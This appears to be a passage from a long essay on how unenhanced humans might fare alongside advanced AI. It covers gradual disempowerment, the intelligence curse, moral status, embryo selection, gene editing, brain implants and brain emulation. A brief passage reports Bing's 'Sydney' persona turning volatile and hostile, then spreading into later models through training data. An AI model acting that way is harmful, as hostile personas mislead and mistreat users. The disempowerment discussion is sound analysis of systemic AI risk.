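Unenhanced people could also lose control of their future without anyone taking their property by force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies serve human interests both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because firms, cultures and governments can't function without people. We rarely notice this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. If AI systems replaced people in most roles, the dependence would end, even if every system did what its operator asked.

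People provide most of the economy's labour and demand. Pay for labour is about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumer spending is close to 70 per cent. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose to rivals that let AI systems decide faster. People also have less reason to train for work that machines may soon do, which speeds up their replacement. As wages disappear, consumers have less influence over what firms produce. People might grow richer for a time while more and more output went to data centres and projects of no use to humans. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't obtain necessities, either because machines outbid them, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario, or because firms no longer find it worthwhile to supply them.

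Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas themselves. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Conversations that users posted online became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines could similarly sustain an ideology that was disastrous for humans. In a milder outcome, human culture might flourish but have little influence, as they think has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America.

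Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education helped create the conditions for democracy. Soldiers and police could also refuse orders. A government that drew its revenue from AI firms and used machines for policing would have less to fear from strikes or protests. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones meant.

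Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to correct another could backfire. For example, a basic income would replace lost wages, but it would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. The property law that Hanson relied on could stay in force throughout. Unenhanced people would keep the titles to their houses and shares, while the government changed taxes, planning rules and pensions by ordinary legislation.

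### States that live on oil

In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the political part of this problem the "intelligence curse". They compare future governments with those that rely on oil revenue. A state that taxes its people's work has reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but one that sells oil can pay its supporters and its army without doing so. AI could give any government or large company a similar source of income.

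Drago and Laine also expect AI to lock in existing differences in power. Rich people today have trouble hiring talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. This leaves room for outsiders such as the Wright brothers, who built their aeroplane with the earnings from their bicycle shop and beat a well-funded rival. If the best AI researcher or manager is a program, anyone with enough computers can run a copy, and talented people without money lose their main way of gaining influence.

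The evidence about oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only around the end of the 1970s, after governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If this is right, the political effect of AI income will depend on who controls it and whether they must answer to voters.

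Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it puts much of the revenue into a public fund. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and comfortable incomes, though little political power. A state can therefore support people whose taxes it doesn't need. But oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, so even the most autocratic depend on people more than a fully automated state would.

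### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He says *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very capable AI could produce mass movements, bans or violent conflict long before such AI exists. Jedlička calls such a break in social development a "social singularity". He also borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through.

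This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Conflict could change its course, but it is less clear that the change would favour unenhanced people. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence government and public opinion. Strikes work best while employers need workers, so people who wait until their jobs have gone will have less power to protect what they have left.

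No society has run without human labour, so the scenario hasn't been tested directly yet. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns it into a flowchart that runs from the spread of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs. The chart helps show where governments might intervene, but it doesn't estimate how likely any step is. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could show whether the process has begun, including AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. If these figures rose for years while governments stayed as responsive to voters as before, that would count against the theory.

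### Would unenhanced people matter less?

The remaining protection for unenhanced people is the moral respect of more capable minds. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the health lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that genetically enhanced people would probably regard ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". They added that ordinary humans might see the danger and attack first. They proposed an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes.

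Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that human groups have always been capable of treating one another this way, and that modern societies restrain them with laws and institutions that don't require everyone to have equal abilities. Peaceful societies already include people with severe mental disabilities and people with exceptional talents. Bostrom also expected a continuous range of modifications overlapping with the natural human range, rather than two separate species. This answer is reasonable for modest genetic enhancement, where the differences would be small and enhanced people would have ordinary parents and friends. It is weaker for superintelligence, which might differ from any human more than humans differ from one another.

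A society might restrain powerful beings while still regarding unenhanced people as less important. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that this would be a mistake. Moral status is the importance that others must give to a being for its own sake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has the full moral status of a person if it can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does.
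2. Beings who have more of this ability do not have higher status.
3. Unenhanced people have this ability, and don't lose it when more capable beings appear.
4. Unenhanced people therefore have the same moral status as the most capable minds.

People already accept something like the second premise when they compare humans. A brilliant judge reasons better than most of her neighbours, but few people think her life is worth more than theirs or that she may take their organs. Buchanan also thought it hard to say what a status higher than personhood would be.

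Equal moral status might still come with unequal rights. Adults do not have a higher status than children, but they manage children's money and overrule their choices. More capable minds could similarly claim to respect unenhanced people while treating them as wards.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Jeff McMahan raised a doubt about the second premise. Many people think humans have a higher moral status than animals because humans have greater mental capacities. If they are right, it is hard to rule out a still higher status for beings whose capacities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those of animals. Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that such a status probably exists. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more, and he saw no good reason for the series to stop at human beings. He thought our inability to imagine a higher status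 was weak evidence against it, because a mouse can't imagine personhood either. He feared that beings with a higher status might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for great benefits, as people sacrifice animals in medical research, and concluded that nobody should create such beings.

Agar's series is short, so it is weak evidence for another level. Buchanan can also reply that being accountable to others is a new kind of relationship, one that a chimpanzee can't enter but that a superintelligence could still have with a human. But a superintelligence might have relationships with its equals that no human could enter, and it might see those as a new kind too.

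### How humans treat other animals

People do not consistently apply Buchanan's threshold. Newborn babies and some people with severe mental disabilities can't be held responsible for their actions, yet the law protects their lives. Pigs may have comparable or greater mental abilities, and farmers kill over a billion of them a year. People usually base this protection on membership of the human species. If more capable minds likewise protected only their own kind, unenhanced people would be excluded, however well they reasoned.

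Defenders of the threshold can say that humans are wrong about babies or pigs, or that babies have a claim for some other reason, such as what they will become. Either reply may save the argument as ethics, but it is a good prediction only if more capable minds will also recognise the moral status of unenhanced people and act on it.

Humans often recognise a moral claim but do little about it. European Union law has described animals as sentient beings since the 1990s but permits their slaughter for food. Worldwide, people kill more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that humans have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, and note that many consumers will pay little to prevent animal suffering. Concern for animals does have some effect when acting on it costs little. The European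 Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012, which raised egg prices slightly but did not stop people eating eggs.

Unenhanced people would have advantages that farm animals lack. They can argue, organise and make contracts, and they may have some influence over what the first very capable machines want. Machines also don't eat meat, so they would have no reason to breed people in cages, though they might still want people's land and energy.

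The cost of supporting unenhanced people could therefore matter a lot. In 2024, the rich countries on the main international aid committee gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income to poorer countries, partly for their own strategic reasons. Giving on that scale could keep everyone comfortable in an economy a thousand times today's size, but not if land and energy became much more expensive.

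## How far could augmentation take a human being?

People who didn't want to depend on the goodwill of more capable minds could try to become more capable themselves. Most research on this uses IQ, a test score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ is an imperfect measure of how well someone solves problems, and tests are unreliable at the extremes, but it gives a rough scale. About one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above average, at an IQ of 190, so the natural human range ends near there.

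In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen aims for many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above average. He thinks people alive now can't work out how to build AGI safely, but that people like these might. One obstacle is what he calls Algernon's law: if a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. There are ways around this, because the brain evolved when food was limited, and evolution had no wires or radios to work with. But the law is a good reason to expect little from pills, and trial results support this. When Roberts and colleagues pooled studies of healthy adults in 2020, methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1. On the IQ scale, that would be two or three points while the drug lasts.

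### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents who want a cleverer child then start with the highest-scoring embryo. Compared with picking one at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

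G = m × r × 15 / √2

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √2 appears because only half of the genetic variance in a population lies between siblings. m is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reports a score that explains 12 per cent of the differences in general ability at age 25, which is a correlation of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12). With ten embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.35 × 15 / 1.41, or about 5.7 points. This is probably too high, because part of what such scores predict comes from differences between families, and siblings share a family.

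Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selecting the best one. An eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than the first ten, while a 101st has only a 1 in 101 chance of being better than the first hundred, and when it is, the margin is usually smaller. Selecting from a thousand embryos therefore gives only about twice the gain of selecting from ten.

Shulman and Bostrom published the best-known estimates in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They assumed in effect that the score captured all the relevant genetic differences between siblings, which they put at a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The table compares the gains under that assumption with those the same formula gives for two recent scores.

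| Number of embryos | Ideal score (2014 assumption) | Score explaining 12% of differences | Correlation of 0.45 among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 15.5 |

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the 2014 estimates, compares a gain of 11.5 IQ points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that screening with the polygenic scores available at the time would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average.

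The last column uses a claim by Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Herasight corrected the correlation for errors in the ability tests, which made it higher. The company has not fully disclosed how it builds its score, so outsiders can't check the accuracy. It also found that the score had only about two-thirds of its usual effect in African Americans and slightly less in East Asian Americans, because the data behind it come mainly from people of European ancestry.

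The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the best of ten embryos could gain at most about 6 IQ points, even with the best possible score of this type. Studies of siblings suggest that the common variants these scores use account for only 14 per cent of the differences in IQ. Much of the gap between this ceiling and Herasight's figure may come from poor tests. UK Biobank, the British health database that many of these studies use, measured reasoning with 13 questions in a few minutes, and roughly 40 per cent of the variation in its results is noise. If similar noise affects Gusev's 14 per cent, the true figure is about 23 per cent and the ceiling is nearly 8 points. So the two sides disagree about whether the best of ten would gain 6 points or 8, and neither supports the old figure of 11.5.

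Parents would usually get less. A typical IVF patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant in the womb. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that selecting among ten embryos with the best genetic score of 2016 could add about 3 IQ points, but only 0.4 to 0.7 after allowing for real patients' losses. *PEStimate*, a newer model of embryo screening for disease, includes failed implantation and also finds that earlier work overestimated the benefit. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Gusev notes that when the same person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the results differ by 8 points on average.

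Ishii (2026) reports in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that parents can already pay companies to help them choose embryos deemed "intelligent", and suggests that governments consider a ban. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready.

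Embryo selection would hardly ever take anyone beyond the natural human range. A child who would have scored 100 on an IQ test might score 105, and one who would have scored 140 might score 145. Still, if every child gained 7 points, the share of people above 145 would roughly quadruple, from 1.3 to 5.7 in a thousand. But fewer than 3 per cent of American babies are born through IVF, and Branwen doubts that usage could ever go much above 10 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over fifty years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

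### Many generations in a laboratory

They thought iterated embryo selection could do far more. Laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less instead of a human generation. Only embryos from the last cycle would become children.

Repeated selection avoids the diminishing returns because each cross reshuffles the genes and produces combinations that no earlier embryo had. With an ideal score, picking the best of 50 embryos once would add about 17 points. Picking the best of ten in each of five cycles also takes 50 embryos, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it could add at most 65 points, and that ten cycles could add at most 130. With scores as accurate as the two recent ones in the table, five cycles might add 30 or 40 points.

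Even these smaller figures assume that a score still predicts accurately far outside the data used to build it. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with variants that have one, and repeated shuffling separates them. A variant that helps an ordinary brain might also help less, or cause harm, when combined with thousands of others. A project would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, which would make the children less closely related to the people who raised them. Branwen guessed in 2016 that the first embryos could cost between $1 million and $100 million.

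Nobody has yet made working human eggs or sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have done this in mice and produced healthy pups. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got them to discard half their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, but all had abnormal chromosomes. Reliable lab-made eggs would also help ordinary selection, since parents could choose among hundreds of embryos.

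Benson-Tilsen is more confident about altering the genes of future children than about any other method. He argues that if a genetic score explains more than about 11 per cent of the differences in IQ, raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by more than three, or about 50 points. The weak point in this argument is the extrapolation, since nobody alive has a score ten standard deviations above average. He thinks that producing the right DNA is probably not that hard, and that the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that determine which genes are active. A cell with excellent DNA but the wrong marks might not develop into a healthy baby.

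### Rewriting genes

Gene editing changes the DNA directly, so in principle the gain doesn't depend on how many embryos the parents have. But the strongest common variants known are worth only about half a point of IQ each, and most are worth much less. A large gain would need perhaps hundreds of edits in a single embryo.

Editing embryos also requires more knowledge than selecting them. Selection can rely on a variant that is merely inherited along with the one that affects the brain, but editing that variant would achieve nothing. Every cut also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 by targeting a single gene, and the changes didn't match the ones he intended. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that making many edits at once "may be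 quite a few years away".

Adults are much harder to edit. In 2025, American doctors corrected one letter of DNA in a baby with a deadly metabolic disease, using particles that naturally collect in the liver. To make an adult cleverer, doctors would have to make hundreds of edits in billions of brain cells. Many of the relevant genes are active only before birth or in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult editing is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but there is no evidence yet that it would raise an adult's intelligence at all.

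The drawback of methods that work on embryos is that children take about twenty years to grow up. A baby conceived today with the best available selection would turn 20 in 2047 and might need several more years of training to do research. These methods wouldn't make the parents any cleverer, so they are of little use to an adult who wants to keep up personally.

### What brain implants can do

Devices could work on adults directly. Almost all of the brain-computer interfaces in human trials help people who can't move or speak. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on neural interfaces, describes a 2023 system that recorded through 192 channels in the brain areas that control speech. Software estimated which sounds the patient was trying to make, and a language model turned them into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation,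 and got 23.8 per cent of them wrong. In a later trial led by the University of California, Davis, a man with motor neurone disease used a system with 256 electrodes at home to communicate at about 56 words a minute, with far fewer errors.

| Device | Electrodes | What it has done or is for |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 16, inside a blood vessel | Lets paralysed people select items on a screen |
| UC Davis trial | 256 | Speech at about 56 words a minute |
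| Neuralink | About 1,000 | Cursor control at about 8 bits a second in its first patient |
| Paradromics | About 1,600 | Speech; US regulators approved a first trial in late 2025 |
| Precision Neuroscience | Up to about 4,000, on the brain's surface | Temporary recording, with prosthetics as the goal |

The number of electrodes is a poor guide to performance. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks, and he set his best scores after the company improved its software.

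Devices that send signals into the nervous system are cruder, but some have been around for decades. The examples here don't transmit anything resembling a thought. A cochlear implant uses about 20 electrodes to let many deaf people follow speech. In a trial published in 2025, a retinal chip with 378 pixels improved the sight of 26 of 32 patients with a common form of blindness. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses, and the latest versions adjust the pulses in response to brain rhythms that accompany symptoms.

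Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, plans to use molecules and ultrasound to reach many more neurons without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Linking the brain to AI is a long-term aim. The company announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026. Its approach is difficult because molecules spread slowly in all directions and the skull distorts sound. The company has not shown that its approach can read individual neurons in a person.

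### Is the link too slow?

A faster connection between brain and computer helps only if the brain has more to send. Musk has often justified Neuralink by saying that people send information to computers far too slowly, and typing on a phone with thumbs is indeed slow.

Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured how much information people convey through their actions in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They used bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people solving Rubik's cubes blindfold, memorising cards and playing video games. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second. They predicted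 that Elon Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits a second, and that he might as well use a telephone.

The trials so far fit this prediction. By the same estimate, speech at 56 words a minute carries 5 to 6 bits a second, and Neuralink's first patient reached 8. The hardware may already be capable of more. Paradromics says its implant picked up more than 200 bits a second in sheep, although this information came from sounds researchers played to the sheep, not from anything the sheep chose to express. Getting information into the brain isn't obviously a bottleneck either. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already deliver data at a very high rate, and that the hard part is making sense of it.

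Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that Zheng and Meister had left out most of what a brain does. Someone who catches herself after tripping processes a lot of information about her muscles and balance without being aware of it. The estimated rate also depends on the method. Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second in a wide range of languages, by looking at syllables and ignoring most of the context that makes words predictable. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they give Musk's argument little support, because fast reflexes don't help anyone do mathematics and 39 bits a second is still far less than the millions a cheap internet connection carries.

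*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) describes a similar limit with a simple model. A person with an implant can buy as much outside computing as they like, but Kitamura assumes that a decision is their own only if the deciding steps happen in the brain. The information the brain exchanges with the machine can't exceed the brain's capacity, Φ. The person's capacity for decisions of their own therefore has a fixed maximum, however powerful the machine becomes. This limit follows from the model's assumptions, not from an experiment, but it explains why a better link might feel more like having a better assistant than like being cleverer.

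A stronger objection to the 10-bit argument is that it measures what people express, while much more information moves within the brain. About 200 million nerve fibres connect its two halves. If a device could connect to those internal signals instead of waiting for finished thoughts, typing speed would be a poor guide to how much it could help.

### Why better prosthetics may not lead there

Taking part in the brain's internal communication is a very different task from restoring speech. To train a speech decoder, researchers ask the patient to attempt a particular sentence, so the software can learn which firing patterns go with which sounds. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* compares decoding from the motor areas to mending "a broken wire between intention and action", since the intention is already complete when the device picks it up. Researchers have no such correct answers for training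 a device to improve reasoning, because nobody knows what the firing patterns of a better thought look like.

The market doesn't push firms towards enhancement either. A few hundred or a few thousand well-placed channels are enough to let a patient move a cursor or speak through a computer, and adding more makes the surgery riskier, produces more heat and makes the device harder to get approved. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million connections, and others think it would take a few hundred million. A device on that scale might need optical cables through the skull, outside power and liquid cooling. A paralysed patient might accept this, but regulators have no medical reason to approve it for a healthy person. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be disastrous if surgeons inserted millions.

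Memory is the most plausible place to start. People can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, so extra working memory could help with almost any difficult problem. In a related 2018 study, Hampson and colleagues improved recall by about 35 per cent in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. They recorded the patterns of activity that occurred when a patient remembered a picture correctly, then stimulated the region with similar patterns. This is evidence that writing signals into the brain can help a mental ability, but the patients were ill and the task was simple, so it doesn't show that anyone could exceed a healthy person's memory.

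A second approach would connect areas of one brain that have few direct links. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain and only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Metal or glass could carry signals faster than nerve fibres do. But natural connections carry signals in both directions and change with learning, and electrodes would copy that only partly.

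Surgeons could also add neurons. Benson-Tilsen suggests at least 100 million, about 0.1 per cent of the brain's total. Clumps of human brain tissue have survived and made connections in the brains of rats and mice. In 2025, two small trials reported that stem-cell-derived neurons survived in people with Parkinson's disease and caused no serious harm. Those cells were meant to replace a missing chemical, but extra neurons for thinking would have to form useful connections in an adult brain. They might also not help if the real limit is communication between brain regions. In Kitamura's model, the ceiling on implants does not apply to added tissue, because the tissue becomes part of the brain that makes the decisions.

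Two people might also link their brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is worth trying because it could take about a hundred times fewer connections than rewiring one brain. The results so far are very modest. In the 2019 BrainNet experiment, two people watched a game similar to Tetris and sent a third person a yes or no about whether to rotate the block. A magnetic coil delivered the signals as flashes of light in the receiver's vision. The groups were right about 81 per cent of the time, but they could have done better by talking. The two halves of one brain start learning to work together before birth, and nobody knows if two adults could learn anything similar.

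### Ceilings and dates

The estimates below combine the evidence above with a good deal of judgement. The dates are when the first enhanced adults might exist if research goes well, not when they probably will.

| Method | Rough ceiling | Earliest enhanced adults | What could change the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 2 or 3 IQ points, while they last | Now | A drug that works in some new way |
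| Best of five to ten embryos | 3 to 8 points | Mid-2040s | Accuracy of scores among siblings |
| Best of hundreds of embryos | 10 to 15 points | Late 2050s | Safe lab-made eggs |
| Iterated selection or many edits to an embryo | 30 to 50 points with present knowledge, possibly over 100 | About 2060 | Whether scores still work far outside the normal range |
| Editing adult brain cells | 30 to 45 points, possibly none | Mid-2040s | Delivery to the brain, and whether adult brains respond |
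| Implants with over a million connections | Unknown | Mid-2040s | Finding a signal that improves thinking |

The date for implants is especially uncertain. The first person in the BrainGate trials received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received about 1,000 twenty years later. At that rate of growth, implants would not reach a million electrodes until the 2080s. The date in the table depends on a new technique arriving much sooner, as Merge Labs hopes. AI could speed up the laboratory work for all of these methods, but trials to check for long-term harm would still take many years, and children would still need years to grow up.

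Few of these gains would take an ordinary person out of the natural range. A gain of 50 IQ points would raise someone from 100 to 150, a level that more than three million living people probably reach. A project would need unusually gifted donors or much more accurate genetic scores than those available now to get past 190 by genetic means. Implants have no such limit in principle, but there is no evidence yet that one can make a healthy person more intelligent.

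## How would uploading work, and how close is it?

Uploading would start with a brain that already works. Nobody would have to discover what makes a thought better, which is a major obstacle for implants, because an accurate enough copy would think as well as the original. The hard part is making the copy. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a way to do it in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The process has roughly six steps:

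1. Preserve the brain with chemicals or cold, so that its structure stops changing.
2. Cut it into very thin slices and scan each one with a microscope.
3. Trace every neuron through the images and find the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
4. Give each neuron and synapse its dynamics, meaning equations for how it responds to signals and how it changes with experience.
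5. Run all the equations together on a computer.
6. Connect the model to a body and surroundings, real or simulated, because a brain with no senses or muscles can't do anything.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on a woman's diary might write just like her, but if asked about a childhood holiday she had never written about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her would either remember the holiday or say that it couldn't.

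### How much detail is enough?

The biggest unknown is how much of a brain's biology the copy has to include. Modeling when each neuron fires might be enough, or the copy might also need the currents inside each neuron, the proteins at each synapse, or the surrounding hormones and supporting cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at different levels of detail, and when a million dollars would buy it.

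| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year forecast in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Small molecules involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

A short calculation gives a similar figure for the first row. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a fairly simple model neuron takes between one and ten million operations a second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the upper end it would take

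86 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 8.6 × 10^17

operations a second. This is 86,000 times Moravec's estimate of 10 trillion, partly because Moravec was asking how much computing could do the brain's job, and copying every neuron is a less efficient way to do it.

The lower rows require far more computation. A computer just fast enough for the first row would need 27 years to simulate one day of life at the level of electrical currents. To simulate one second at the level of single molecules, the same computer would need about 20 million times the present age of the universe.

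Estimates vary even for simple neurons. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10^14 operations a second, while Schons, who led their project, gives 50 to 100 times as much in his own essay. His total for a human brain is about 10^19. The dates in the table were too early. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations a second on the standard speed test. It cost about $600 million.

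Still, computing is probably not the main obstacle if simple models of neurons are good enough. Schons estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), and some AI data centres already have more than that. The copy would run slowly, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. If the copy needs much more detail, the computers could be decades away or physically impossible.

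### Mapping the wiring

In 2024, researchers published the first wiring map of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins separate neurons, and correcting its work took about 33 person-years. A map released in 2025 covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that helps control its legs and wings.

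In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The cube contains an estimated 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, so researchers can compare the cells' activity with their connections. By January 2025, however, people had checked the long output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons. The largest mapped human sample is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain.

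| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | About 500 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Images at a resolution of 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Cost of a wiring map | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | Low hundreds of millions | About 100 billion |

The costs are estimates by Schons, who assumes that software will soon do nearly all the checking. The fly figure is for an additional map, and the other figures are for a first map. He got the human figure by multiplying the mouse figure by about a thousand.

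The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm map to about $100 for a small animal such as a fly. Mouse neurons are bigger and have more branches, so checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, checking a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, and a human brain $86 trillion.

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that having people check a map of a mouse brain would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that it cuts the human work about eightyfold. If it did equally well across a whole mouse brain, the checking would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million.

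Expansion microscopy could also make scanning cheaper by letting researchers use light microscopes instead of the electron microscopes they have relied on. Light microscopes can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, so researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which makes it swell. At twentyfold expansion, a detail 10 nanometres across becomes large enough to see with light. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, which helps them work out what each cell does.

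Scanning a human brain would still be an enormous job. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers used expansion microscopy to scan about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to scan a mouse brain and 890,000 years to scan a human one. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 89,000 microscopes.

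### Why the worm still has no emulation

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation of the worm.

The wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how they affect each other. A neuron can excite its neighbours or inhibit them, strongly or weakly. If we knew only the wiring, and each of the 300 neurons could do either, 2^300 (about 10^90) models would fit the same map. Biologists can rule out most of these because they know which chemicals most of the worm's neurons release. They would still have to find the strength of every connection and how each neuron responds to its inputs.

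Signals also travel outside the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons that don't touch. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some of them bypassed the synapses.

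More recordings would help, but the worm is hard to record because its body bends constantly and its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half the neurons and last only minutes.

Modellers therefore have to fill in the missing values. BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, has 136 neurons with realistic shapes. Its developers tested five of their neuron models against electrical recordings from living cells. They then had a computer adjust the connections until the network's activity resembled real recordings. The simulated worm crawls in a lifelike zigzag towards a chemical. This is progress, but other settings might produce the same zigzag, so the model could reproduce the behaviour without capturing what causes it in a real worm.

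Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted the worms' brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their accuracy continued, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### What the larger models leave out

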